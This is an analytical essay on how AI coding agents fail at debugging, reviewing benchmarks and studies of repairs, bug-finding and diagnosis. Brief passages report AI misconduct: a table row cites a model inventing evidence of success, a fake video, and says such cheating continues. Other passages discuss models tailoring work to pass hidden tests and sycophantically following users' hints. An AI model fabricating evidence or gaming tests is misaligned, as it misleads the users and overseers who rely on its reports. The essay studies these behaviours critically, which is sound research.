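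All ten submissions also solved 61 bugs whose fixes were probably not in the training data. Most of these bugs required changes to only one file, and 21 of the reports suggested a solution. For example, one report suggested that the web framework Flask raise a `ValueError` when given an empty name, which is what the fix does. An agent can solve such a task without much diagnosis. For the other 40 bugs, the agents had neither a suggested solution nor, as far as BenchChecker could detect, a remembered one. All ten submissions failed on another 25 bugs whose fixes were probably not in the training data. None of those reports suggested a solution, and 15 of the bugs required changes to several files.

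### Newer models and newer tasks

Anthropic has tried to rule out memorization as the reason for its models' progress. According to *Overview*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model solved 93.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and its SWE-bench results held up after aggressive filtering for memorized problems. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* quotes a footnote in which Anthropic similarly reports that Claude Opus 4.7 kept its lead over Opus 4.6 when the company excluded problems that showed signs of memorization. It objects that Anthropic did not identify those problems.

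This makes it less likely that memory explains the whole improvement. But a filter that looks for resemblance to the official fix is an imperfect test for memory. As Wu and colleagues point out, a capable model may arrive at the same patch on its own, and a model that remembers the idea may write it differently.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) describes two ways to avoid testing a model on solutions it may remember. Researchers can use only bugs reported after the model's training data ends, or have experts write new tasks and keep the solutions private. Scores on old and new tasks are still hard to compare. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.27% of Chen and colleagues' newer tasks, but researchers can't attribute that gap to memory, because the newer bugs may be harder.

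## What went wrong in 243 failed repairs

A success rate doesn't show what agents got wrong when they failed. To find out, Jiang, Huang and colleagues read through 243 failed repairs by hand for *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026).

The study drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Verified and gave each one three times to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, all from 2025. Of the 900 attempts, 657 (73%) passed the benchmark's tests. Half of the tasks came from Django. The benchmark's reviewers had expected an experienced engineer who knew the code to finish 91 of the 100 tasks within an hour each. The harness was deliberately simple and only let the agents run shell commands. The model submitted its work in every run, so no attempt failed by hitting the limit on steps or cost.

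### Tracing a failure to its earliest cause

Jiang and colleagues first compared each failed patch with the human patch that the project had accepted. If the difference didn't explain the failure, they restored the project to its state at the time and read the surrounding code. They then used the log to find the earliest step where the agent strayed from every path to a correct repair. When an agent's own reproduction passed but the official tests failed, they also examined those tests. They counted such a patch as correct only if several reviewers agreed that it fixed the reported problem and did what the human patch was meant to do.

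Each failure got a single label, for its earliest decisive cause.

| Stage | What went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | Misread report or missing domain knowledge (44), misleading hint (27) | 71 | 29% |
| Localization | Missed a place that also needed changing | 17 | 7% |
| Strategy and logic | Right place, but an incomplete fix, a wrong approach or a hard-coded value | 90 | 37% |
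| Implementation | A command failed without the agent noticing | 4 | 2% |
| Validation | Plausible or correct patch rejected (40), side effects or code that ran at the wrong moment (21) | 61 | 25% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that finding the faulty code is no longer a main obstacle. But an agent that opened the wrong file because it misread the bug report is counted only under problem understanding, so the 17 localization failures understate how often agents edited the wrong place. Agents also find faulty code more easily in familiar projects, as the disguised version of Django showed.

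Finding the right file may not be enough either. The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines* describes SWE-Explore, a benchmark of 848 problems that scores only the search for relevant code. Its reference answers are the passages that successful agents read before fixing the bug. An agent could skip some of these passages and still fix the bug, so a low score is consistent with finding few localization failures in the hand-read logs.

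The 243 failures come from far fewer than 243 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 69 tasks in all three runs and 7 in only some of them. It never solved the other 24, which account for 72 of its 82 failures. One difficult task can add nine failures to the table, three from each model. Each model also failed exactly nine times because of a misleading hint, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign of a shared limitation. But three tasks that every model failed in every run would give the same numbers, so the category may rest on very few bug reports.

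### Three rejected patches

Django's development server restarts itself whenever a programmer changes the code, but it lost any Python startup options set with `-X`, such as `-X utf8`. Gemini found where Django builds the restart command and added the missing options. It added `-X` and `utf8` to the argument list as two items, while the human patch added a single item, `-Xutf8`. Python accepts both forms, but the official test compares the list item by item with the human version, so it rejected a patch that had fixed the bug.

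Gemini didn't match the style of the line just above, which builds a similar option, `-W`, as a single item. A maintainer might well ask for consistency in review, but the difference in style has no bearing on whether the model understood the bug.

The second patch concerns HEAD requests, which programs use to get a page's headers from a web server without the page itself. Django's development server sent the page anyway. One of Gemini's patches discarded the content and sent only the headers, which removed the reported symptom. However, the response could still include the header `Content-Length: 0`, which marks the page as empty. HTTP requires the server to either give the length that an ordinary request would return or leave the header out. The human patch removes the header along with the content.

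This is a real defect, and the model could have caught it without knowing the rule. If it had requested the same page both ways and compared the headers, it would have seen that the length was wrong.

The third case is from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. One of its functions computes ROC curves, which show how many real and false alarms a classifier raises as the threshold for an alarm falls. The curve has to start at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that nothing raises an alarm. For that first point, the library set the threshold to the highest score plus 1. If the scores were probabilities and the highest was 0.9, the first threshold was 1.9, which can't be a probability. The person who reported this suggested working around it by capping the thresholds at 1 when the scores look like probabilities. Gemini's patch did roughly that. The human fix set the first threshold to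 infinity, which is above any score.

Jiang and colleagues use this case to show that models follow a reporter's hint instead of thinking about the algorithm. They think the cap may stop the curve from starting at (0, 0). But the patch they print prevents this by always setting the first threshold above the highest score. If the top score is 0.9, the patch sets the first threshold to 1. If the top score is exactly 1, the cap would make the threshold equal to the score, so the patch adds 1 and sets the threshold to 2.

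Gemini's solution is clumsy, and it doesn't fix the problem the reporter described when the top score is 1. But it does check for the requirement it supposedly ignored. The maintainers' fix also departs from the request, since infinity is even further above 1 than 1.9 is. Their fix is neater, but nothing in the reporter's suggestion pointed to it.

### Which failures count against understanding

In 40 of the 243 failures, the tests rejected plausible or correct patches. These failures aren't evidence against understanding, and counting them as successes would raise the success rate from 73% to 77%. OpenAI's audit had already found many tests in the same benchmark that reject such patches.

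In the other 21 validation failures, the patch broke something or ran its code at the wrong moment. In one task, the astronomy library Astropy was converting low-precision numbers to a more precise format when it should have left them alone. Claude's patch converted everything except decimal and complex numbers, apparently without considering what else that included. It turned true/false values into numbers, which broke a test elsewhere. The human patch converted only integers.

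Missing domain knowledge is weaker evidence against reasoning. A programmer who had never read the HTTP specification could reason well about Django and still make the same mistake with the header, though one might expect a competent person to notice the gap and look up the rule. The 44 failures in this group also include misread reports, which would be better evidence about comprehension, but the published count doesn't separate the two.

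The 27 failures from misleading hints also include cases where the agent followed an old "to do" comment in the code. Jiang and colleagues attribute them to sycophancy, the models' tendency to agree with users. A sycophantic agent may implement a suggestion that it is able to recognize as wrong.

Following the suggestion also usually makes sense. Many bug reports come from people who know the project well, and some propose exactly the right fix, as in the Flask example. A study of failed attempts includes only the cases in which the advice was bad. Showing that a hint caused the failure would require deleting it from the report and rerunning the task. Jiang and colleagues recommend telling agents to treat users' hints as unproven hypotheses, but didn't include these failures in their tests of better instructions.

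The remaining group, strategy and logic, is the largest and most relevant. In these failures, the agent found the right code but produced a faulty repair, most often an incomplete one. In another Astropy task, a user got an error when trying to save tables with extra header rows. Claude fixed the saving, but the code that reads tables back in still skipped a fixed number of lines, so it treated the new headers as data and crashed. A programmer who thought about what the saved file was for might have tested whether it could be read.

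Even in this group, some tasks had requirements that the report didn't state. The report in the Astropy task covered only saving, but the tests also checked reading. In a Django task, the report mentioned only a `TypeError`, but the tests also required the program to handle a `ValueError`. Jiang and colleagues blame the model in the first case and the benchmark in the second. Both judgements are defensible, but they depend on how much a programmer should infer from a short report.

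A third task was to make the code checker Pylint follow a standard for where Linux programs keep their files. GPT-5 used the standard folder for data, while the human patch used the folder for temporary cached files. Jiang and colleagues classify this as hard-coding, because GPT-5 wrote a Linux path into the program where the human patch used a library to determine the path. That is a fair criticism of the code, but the patch may have failed the tests simply because it used a different folder.

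Four of the failures were in implementation. In one, a scikit-learn function that groups numbers into bins placed the bin edges halfway between neighbouring cluster centres without sorting the centres first. GPT-5 correctly identified this and wrote a command to add the missing step. The command didn't match the text in the file, so it changed nothing, but it reported no error. When the bug persisted, GPT-5 concluded that its diagnosis had been incomplete and sorted the finished edges instead.

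If the centres are 1, 5 and 3, the edges halfway between them are 3 and 4. Those are already in order, so sorting them changes nothing. Sorting the centres first would give edges of 2 and 4. GPT-5 had gone from fixing the root cause to hiding a symptom because it never checked whether its edit had reached the file. It evidently could diagnose the bug, so this failure can't support a claim about competence.

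Excluding the 40 rejections, the 44 failures of knowledge or reading and the 27 misleading hints leaves 132 failures, or about 15% of all attempts. This figure is rough because some of the 44 should be included in it, and some of the 132 come from hidden requirements or have little to do with debugging. One of the localization failures, for example, involved no bug. The task was to add a new parameter to all of Django's database constraints, and the models carelessly missed a class in a separate folder for one type of database.

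### Differences between runs, and what better instructions repaired

Claude solved 16 of the 100 tasks in some runs but not others, GPT-5 did so on 14, and Gemini on 7. Given the totals, between 16 and 31 of Claude's 70 failures were on tasks it solved in another run, as were 16 to 28 of GPT-5's 91 failures and 10 of Gemini's 82. These failures don't show that the bugs were beyond the models, but the successes are weak evidence too, since a run may pass because it happens to write `-Xutf8` as one item.

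Failed runs also used many more tokens. GPT-5 wrote about 15,800 on average when it failed and 8,200 when it succeeded. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as unproductive looping. But the agents failed more often on hard tasks, and hard tasks need more work whether or not the agent loops. Comparing a model's failed and successful runs on the same task would be fairer, because the difficulty would be the same.

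Jiang and colleagues reran some of the tasks that models had failed in every run, this time with a warning in the prompt. For the Django task with the two error types, they gave a general warning that reports may be incomplete and that hidden tests often cover more than the report describes. All three models then handled both errors and passed.

The models had been able to do this all along. But the warning contained information only about the grader, not about Django, and a model that writes more thorough code when it learns of hidden tests may be trying to pass the tests rather than to serve users. Højmark and colleagues tried to resolve the same ambiguity with o3. A prompt asking for thoroughness on behalf of future users, with no mention of tests, would have helped to distinguish these two explanations.

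The other case that Jiang and colleagues describe was a Django task about the maximum length of a text field. The official test required the number 20, for example, but some patches had stored the text "20". Both produce the same web page. This time Gemini was warned specifically that strict comparisons require the original data type and that some of Django's helper functions turn numbers into text. It went from no successes to passing every time. Because the warning nearly gave away the answer, this mainly shows that the original failure had nothing to do with skill.

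Warnings did not fix the failures caused by missing domain knowledge. That is unsurprising if they only told the model to be careful, because being careful doesn't teach it a rule about HTTP headers. Pasting the relevant passage of the specification into the prompt would show whether the model had lacked the rule or failed to apply it. It would remove the header if it had only lacked the rule, and otherwise still send a length of zero.

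### The missing human failures

Jiang and colleagues set out to learn how models fail differently from human developers, and they conclude that some of the models' errors are new. Their human examples are patches that the projects had merged, meaning accepted into the official code. The developers who wrote them often knew the project well, could ask other developers questions and may have revised their work after review. The tests were written to go with these patches. The study therefore compares the models' failed attempts with human work that had already succeeded.

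A fair comparison would use people's failed attempts. Researchers could give the same 100 reports to competent programmers who don't know the projects, forbid questions, hide the tests and accept only the first submission. Many would presumably write `-X` and `utf8` as two items. Some would fix how tables are saved but forget to fix how they are read. And most programmers have edited a file, seen no effect, and started doubting a correct idea before noticing that they had never saved the change. Without such a comparison, the study can't show which failures a competent programmer would have avoided, and the argument from failure depends on knowing that.

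The study also leaves out incorrect patches that passed the tests. Those attempts count among the 657 successes, and nobody read their logs.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

All three models and the benchmark have since been superseded. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, developed a newer benchmark, FrontierCode, which tests whether the people who run a project would merge the agent's change. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers of public projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task.

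The maintainers divide their criteria into blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it, and less serious criteria such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Besides running tests, the graders check that the solution changes only the code it needs to and that the agent's own tests fail on the original code.

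Several of these methods address the problems that Jiang and colleagues found. A language model can adapt the official tests to names and wording that differ from the reference solution, which might have let Gemini's `-X` patch pass. Each task's author also tries to pass with a deliberately incomplete solution, then tries to write a correct solution that the criteria wrongly reject.

A patch can produce the right output and still not do what the task requires. In one task, the agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` and use it for every warning in a program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will get there. A maintainer would have good reason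 to reject this patch, but it is weak evidence that the model misunderstood what the program does.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with larger changes and 43% more blockers. The new version puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning unstated requirements that an agent should be able to infer. For example, if a report describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. By this standard, handling only the `TypeError` might well be the model's fault, although Jiang and colleagues blamed the test.

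Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The score is the share of solutions that clear every blocker multiplied by the average mark of those solutions, so 49.1% doesn't mean that a maintainer would reject half of the model's work. Since no mark exceeds 100%, at least 49.1% of the solutions must have cleared every blocker. If the average mark was 80%, about 61% did.

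Scores also fall as the number of blockers rises, even if the model is no worse at any one of them, because each blocker is another chance to fail. If a model clears each blocker 95% of the time, going from ten blockers to fourteen lowers its chance of clearing them all from 60% to 49%. Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on the previous version. The open model Kimi K3 fell much further between the two versions, from 44.2% to 17.7%, so the new demands affect some models far more than others.

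The tasks aren't public, which makes contamination less likely than in SWE-bench Verified. Remembering a project's official fix would also help a model less, because the reference solution differs from the merged change in 80% of the tasks. Cognition's reviewers often found that the merged code mishandled unusual cases. In one project, an agent checking the task found a security hole in the merged version, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers after people confirmed it.

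## Finding bugs that nobody has pointed out

Nobody had reported the security hole that Cognition's agent found in that merged change. The best-known debugging tests don't measure whether a model can find a bug without being told it exists. Agents on SWE-bench Verified start from a bug report, and the prompt told the models that located nearly every planted bug in short exercises that there was one. A programmer checking new code has to suspect a fault, trigger it, and then explain it. Several benchmarks from 2026 test this, including *Active-SWE* (2026), which has 1,663 tasks where agents must find and repair bugs without a report.

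### Why exposing a fault takes a hypothesis

The following Python function should return the length of the longest run of equal numbers in a non-empty list.

```python
def longest_run(values):
    best = run = 1
    for i in range(1, len(values)):
        if values[i] == values[i - 1]:
            run += 1
        else:
            best = max(best, run)
            run = 1
    return best
```

The function correctly returns 3 for `[4, 4, 4, 7]`. But it records a run only when a different number follows, so it misses a run at the end of the list and returns 1 for `[7, 4, 4, 4]`. An input exposes the fault only if the last run is longer than all the others, which happens in about 2.4% of random lists of twenty digits. Someone who tries lists without a guess about what might be wrong will probably see the function pass every time, while someone who suspects the end of the list needs only one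 test.

Bansal, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *VIBEPASS*, gave twelve models 173 nearly correct programs and asked for inputs that would expose their bugs. Other models had written the programs as answers to competitive programming problems, and half of the programs passed at least 71% of the official tests. The model being tested had to supply an input and the correct output for it. Scripts written by GPT-5 mini checked that the input obeyed the problem's rules. The test counted if an accepted human solution produced the stated output and the faulty program did not.

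| Model | Valid input | Input exposes the fault | Correct output as well | Same, when the model first had to detect the bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 models | 86.4% | 63.8% | 61.3% | 49.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 75.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.4% | 69.4% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.6% | 31.8% | 26.0% | 15.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote valid inputs more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but only about a third of its valid inputs exposed the fault. Following the input format is evidently much easier than working out where a program might fail. Models that found an exposing input almost always predicted the right output too, so Bansal and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is forming a hypothesis about the fault. That is true on average but not for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which lost 15.6 points to invalid inputs and only 4.6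 to valid inputs that didn't expose the fault.

In the last column, the model first had to decide whether the program was faulty. On average, models recognized 71.4% of the 173 programs as faulty. All of the programs were faulty, so a model that always answered "buggy" would have scored 100%, and the figure doesn't measure how often these models would call correct code buggy.

The problems were also unusually hard. Bansal and colleagues kept the ones that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had mostly failed to solve, and the competition sites rate 73% of the final set as hard. The study has no human scores, so it can't show whether a competent programmer would score above 61%.

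### Searching a running application

Some bugs appear only after a user has clicked through several screens. *SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 of them, each from a different open-source web application. An agent receives the code, a running copy of the application, a browser and a one-sentence request that doesn't describe the bug, such as "Find and fix issues in Focalboard's board sharing and membership."

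Another AI agent, running GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each repair by following written instructions in the repaired application. It checks that the bug is gone and that nearby features still work, without seeing the code. Yao and colleagues had reproduced every bug by hand. The grader was right at least 99% of the time on the original buggy versions and the official fixes.

The best of fifteen agents, Grok 4.6, passed 59.0% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed 56.5%. For fourteen of the agents, GPT-5.6 Luna also read the logs to determine how far each run had got:

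- 75.4% of runs reached the feature that contained the bug.
- 50.0% identified the faulty behaviour.
- 43.8% diagnosed the cause.
- 40.8% ended with a sound fix.

A third of the runs that reached the right feature therefore failed to identify what was wrong with it. Few of the runs that did identify the problem failed later. The middle figures depend on one model's reading of the logs, but the grader confirmed the last figure in the browser.

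Agents often missed a bug because they never tried the action that triggers it. In a question-and-answer application, Grok 4.6 accepted and unaccepted answers but never opened a question through its short link, where the bug was. Choosing what to try requires guessing what users do, much as finding a bad input for `longest_run` requires guessing about the end of the list.

The agents also seldom used the application unless told to. Yao and colleagues' standard prompt instructed them to test in the browser like a real user. Without that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna opened the browser on 2 of 200 tasks and GLM 5.3 on 6. GLM 5.3's success rate fell from 43.5% to 31.5%, though GPT-5.6 Luna's fell only from 42.0% to 39.5%. Both could evidently use a browser, so the test without the instruction measured performance more than competence.

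No people attempted these tasks either. Somebody eventually found each bug, but perhaps only after many people had used the application for months. One tester given only an afternoon and a vague request might miss many of them.

### Bugs noticed and then dismissed

An agent can also see a bug and decide that the behaviour is intended. One task uses Focalboard, a tool for managing projects on shared boards. When a user shares a board with a colleague, the board should appear in the colleague's sidebar, but it doesn't. Seeing the bug takes nine steps and two accounts. Yao and colleagues inspected four agents' runs on this task, and all four reached the empty sidebar. Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3 treated it as a bug and fixed it. GPT-6 Astra went on to other problems without comment. Claude Opus 5 concluded that the behaviour was intended because the application's existing tests didn't require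 the sidebar to change.

That reason has some merit, since tests often record what the developers wanted. But developers can forget to test something, and a user who shares a board presumably wants the other person to find it.

Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, found many more dismissals. They gave fourteen models 500 tasks, each of which was to decide whether a C program of up to about 400 lines had a particular property, such as always finishing or never accessing memory it shouldn't. Half of the programs violated the property, and formal verification tools had established the correct answers.

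In one run of the experiment, the models missed 1,069 violations. Claude Opus 4.7 then sorted the wrong answers by cause, and Bayer and colleagues reviewed some of them by hand. In 44%, the model had never considered the input or sequence of events that triggers the fault. In 27% (292 cases), it had identified the fault but then argued that it wasn't one.

One of the programs sets aside 40 bytes for a record and then writes 41 bytes of zeros into it. Devstral 2, a model from the French company Mistral, calculated both sizes and identified the extra byte. It called this acceptable because the byte would still land in memory the program could use, so nothing would crash. That may well be true in practice, but the prompt defined any access outside a valid block as a violation, whether or not it caused a crash. The model worked out what the program would do but misapplied the rule it had been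 asked to check.

A second example is closer to a plain mistake. The program starts with any positive whole number and subtracts 2 until it reaches 0. The variable can't hold negative numbers, so subtracting 2 from 1 wraps around to the largest value it can hold, 2³² − 1. That value is also odd, so a program that starts with an odd number never reaches 0 and runs forever. Mistral Large 3 described the wraparound but then wrote that repeatedly subtracting 2 from an odd number would eventually give 0.

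By the published success rates, about three quarters of the missed violations came from the six weakest models. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 92.0% of the 250 violations. Size made little difference among the Mistral models, which detected between 41.7% and 50.2% although the largest has over 80 times as many parameters as the smallest. GPT-OSS 20B, which is much smaller than the largest Mistral model, detected 84.1%, but it also raised false alarms on about 15% of the correct programs, compared with 2% for Mistral Large 3. Some of the difference in detection may therefore come from how readily a model reports an error.

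Further training can make a model better at finding bugs. Bayer and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 3,208 records from a tool that works through a program for all possible inputs and shows how an error arises. When the trained model also wrote out its reasoning, it detected 67.3% of the violations, compared with 49.4% for the original model answering directly. Neither the training nor the written reasoning alone improved detection nearly as much. Training on the same programs without the records made the model worse.

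### Staying with the first explanation

In a distributed system, several computers exchange messages to do one job, so a failure may appear far from its cause. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 120 real bugs from eleven such systems. Someone has already reported each failure, and the agent must explain it by naming the responsible lines of code, but does not write a patch. Three people independently marked those lines for each bug and then settled their differences.

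GPT-6 Astra named 86.1% of the responsible files on average, but only 72.6% of the responsible blocks of code, which are typically four lines long. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well. Over half of the blocks that each model named were not in the answer key. When the bug report had no usable record of where the program had failed, GPT-6 Astra found 94.8% of the responsible blocks if the text named a faulty function, but 65.6% if it named none of the faulty code.

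Jiang, Liu and colleagues blame "tunnel vision", in which agents settle early on a plausible explanation and keep elaborating it. Their main example comes from ZooKeeper, which keeps copies of data on several servers that elect a leader. In a group of three servers, the leader saves a change to disk, but the other two restart before they receive it. When the old leader restarts later, it restores the change from disk and then has data that the others lack.

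The report focuses on the election, and many runs searched only the folder with the election and synchronization code and produced coherent explanations based on it. But according to the answer key, the cause is that a shutdown function in the parent folder keeps old data in memory across a restart. GPT-5.3-Codex missed this in one attempt but found it in another, after adding "clear" and "shutdown" to its search terms.

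The example isn't entirely clear-cut. One printed version of the answer key also includes a function in the election folder, so an agent that searched only there could have found part of the answer.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues examined the logs of 124 runs and counted how often the agent's final diagnosis named neither of the first two source files it had opened. This happened in only 9 of the 80 successful runs, which they take as a sign that agents rarely recover from a wrong start. But an agent that opens the right file at the beginning doesn't need to recover. The 44 failed runs are more informative. In 27 of them, the agent still blamed at least one of the first two files, as tunnel vision would predict. In the other 17, it blamed only other files and was still wrong.

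The logs also provide little evidence about the newest models. Of the 124 runs, 103 used the OpenCode harness, which the main experiment paired only with GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini.

Agents in this benchmark had little chance to test their explanations, because the prompts discouraged long test runs and failures that involve several servers are hard to reproduce. Zeller gave up his first hypothesis because he could stop the program and look at the data. An agent that can only read code has to notice by itself that its explanation leaves something out.

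The grading may be stricter than a colleague's would be. Jiang, Liu and colleagues reviewed 20 diagnoses by GPT-5.4 that had scored zero. Four described the failure correctly but blamed a different place in the code where an engineer might also intervene. The other 16 were wrong or incomplete. Nobody measured how well engineers unfamiliar with these systems would do.

### From a failing test to a repair

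The repair results in *VIBEPASS* and *SWEeper-Bench* seem to conflict. In *VIBEPASS*, a test that exposes the fault hardly helped. Eleven of the models also had to fix the programs. They succeeded 47.6% of the time when they knew only that there was a bug, 45.9% when they had a test from the first experiment, and 41.6% when they first wrote a new test themselves. Many of those tests were wrong and may have misled the models. But even on programs where both tests were sound, the models succeeded 63.9% of the time without a test, 57.8% with the supplied test, and 64.2% with their own.

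In *SWEeper-Bench*, by contrast, 93% of the runs that diagnosed the cause ended with a sound fix. The bugs in those runs may have been the easier ones, so Yao and colleagues also gave five agents a description of each bug. The agents fixed about 96% of the bugs with the description, compared with between 35.0% and 51.5% after the vague request.

Much of the contrast comes from what the agent knows when it starts the repair. A failing test shows a symptom, such as `longest_run` returning 1 for `[7, 4, 4, 4]` when it should return 3, and the agent still has to work out why. A diagnosis gives the cause, which here is that the function never compares the last run with the best one so far. The agent then has little left to work out, because the function only needs to return the larger of `best` and `run`.

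Even a diagnosis might not have been enough to repair many of the *VIBEPASS* programs. In one problem that Bansal and colleagues print, the solver can replace neighbouring numbers in a list with their sum, and must make the longest possible list that never decreases. From `[5, 2, 2]`, the best possible length is 1. Suppose a program outputs 7 for some longer list when the correct answer is 8. The test shows that the program missed a better combination, but it doesn't show how to find the best one quickly among 100,000 numbers. The repair may require a new algorithm. Consistent with this, the eleven models were about as good at writing a correct solution from scratch (60.4%) as at repairing a faulty one without a test (58.6%).

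The web applications mostly worked, and a fix could be as small as the single function call Focalboard needed. The agent could also run the application afterwards and look at the result, whereas the *VIBEPASS* models apparently had to work from the prompt alone.

Yao and colleagues' descriptions also contained strong hints about the bugs. According to the one for Focalboard, sharing a board should put it in the new member's default sidebar category, which is almost exactly what the missing call does. Many real bug reports are less helpful. Even with a report for every failure, GPT-6 Astra missed over a quarter of the responsible code in the distributed systems.

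Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested directly how much a diagnosis helps, though only on six bugs. An agent edited the responsible code in 2 of 18 attempts without a diagnosis, in 9 with a good diagnosis, and in none with a bad one. The good diagnoses clearly helped, but the difference between having a bad diagnosis and having none could easily be chance. In half of its attempts with a good diagnosis, the agent never changed the code that the diagnosis pointed to.

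### Different bugs from the ones maintainers fix

All of these benchmarks score models on a bug chosen in advance. A real program contains many bugs, and nobody has a complete list. For *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took 20 public projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that were already in the code and that maintainers cared enough about to fix over the next 18 months. They then had ten models search the old code without access to the later history.

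An agent that had to check a whole project in one session reported very little and found fewer than 1% of these bugs. Paina and colleagues therefore divided the projects into 740 small groups of files and used a separate session for each. This raised the share of bugs found roughly tenfold. GPT-5.6 Sol at a high effort setting did best, finding 20.8% of the bugs for $1,185. With this setup, no more than 8.1% of any model's reports matched a bug that the maintainers had fixed.

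Most of the other reports described real bugs too. A panel of AI judges had to demonstrate each sampled bug by running the code, and it confirmed about 85% of those on which it reached a verdict. One of the researchers graded 180 reports without knowing the panel's verdicts. The researcher and the panel agreed on 93% of the 131 reports on which both reached a verdict. The confirmation rate was only 64% to 73% for Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3.

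Even a perfect search would not have matched the list exactly, because maintainers will keep fixing old bugs after the 18 months. Paina and colleagues estimate that if an agent reported exactly the bugs maintainers would fix within five to ten years, only 26% to 47% of its reports would be on the list. The list also has errors. Language models compiled it from the projects' histories, and a manual check rejected 12 of 100 entries.

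The agents and the maintainers also found different kinds of bugs. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' reports but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing code for a kind of input that the program was supposed to accept made up 7.7% of the agents' reports and 18.0% of the maintainers' fixes. More of the bugs that the maintainers fixed appeared only in a particular environment (10.8%, compared with 4.7% for the agents) or were visible only to someone looking at the output on a screen (3.8%, compared with 0.7%).

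This pattern could arise because the two groups had different information. The agents mostly read code, where a wrong comparison is visible in a single line. Maintainers hear from users, who complain when the program rejects a file it should open. A programmer who read the same files without seeing any user complaints might well report the same kinds of bugs as the agents, but Paina and colleagues didn't have anyone do that.

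The agents agreed with one another a great deal. Even within a single type of bug, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna typically overlapped about six times as much with each other as with the maintainers' list. When all nine GPT-5.6 Luna runs found a bug on the list, other models found it 87% of the time. The models may share habits about where to look, or some bugs may be easy for anyone who reads the code to see.

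*SWEeper-Bench* scores are harder to interpret for the same reason, because an agent gets credit only for fixing the chosen bug. GPT-6 Astra left Focalboard's empty sidebar to work on other problems, some of which may have been real bugs that no user had reported.

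## Whether such errors show a lack of understanding

The argument from failure depends on its third premise, that a system which understood the code would not fail in the ways language models do. No benchmark tests this premise directly. The support a failure gives it depends on what the model could see and run, and on what else could have caused the failure.

| Case | Models and dates | What the model could see and run | Error | Do newer models repeat it? | Best rival explanation |
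|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lionkor's guessing game | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Yes-or-no answers, no code | Contradicted a confirmed answer | Unknown | The game withheld the most useful clue |
| Sutskever's two bugs | Unnamed, 2025 | A chat, with no surviving record | Brought back a bug it had fixed | Sometimes, but agents now more often get stuck | Outdated or cluttered context |
| Luu's fake video | GPT-5.0 or 5.1, mid-2025 | The whole project, with commands | Invented evidence | Cheating continues, at very different rates | Training that rewarded claims of success |
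| Haroon and colleagues' planted bugs | Ten models, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | One program and its description, nothing to run | Lost 78% of the bugs after harmless changes | Hardly, on the shorter programs of Daxerer and colleagues | Lucky first answers |
| Chen and colleagues' disguised projects | GPT-5.1 and three small models, 2025 and 2026 | The whole project, with commands | Solved 6 to 14 points fewer tasks | No test of the strongest models | Extra searching under a step limit |
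| Jiang and colleagues' failed repairs | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 (2025) | The whole project, with commands | Incomplete or misdirected fixes | Partly, on harder tasks | Requirements missing from the report |
| Bansal and colleagues' hidden bugs | Twelve models, up to Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | One program and its problem statement | Found no input that exposed the fault | Yes, in web applications | Unusually hard problems |

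Language models' errors on planted bugs nearly disappeared, at least in short programs. If a lack of understanding built into language models caused the errors, they should have persisted. This counts against the objection that a lack of understanding would explain every row of the table, whereas otherwise each row needs a different excuse.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) makes a smaller comparison, running GPT-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet in the same harness on a Django bug that made a number-formatting function lose digits. The runs took 36 and 37 actions. Claude read the code, reproduced the bug, fixed it with a single edit and checked the result. GPT-4's run had no step for reproducing the bug or checking the fix. This is only one task, but it shows that treating an old model's habits as those of language models in general can be misleading.

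The critic's best current evidence is in the last row, since agents still miss many bugs that nobody has pointed out to them.

### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished in 1965 between what speakers know about their language and what they say on a given occasion. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the right form. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to machines, using examples from psychology. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But they stare longer at puppet shows in which an object floats without support, which suggests that they expected it to fall. They may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

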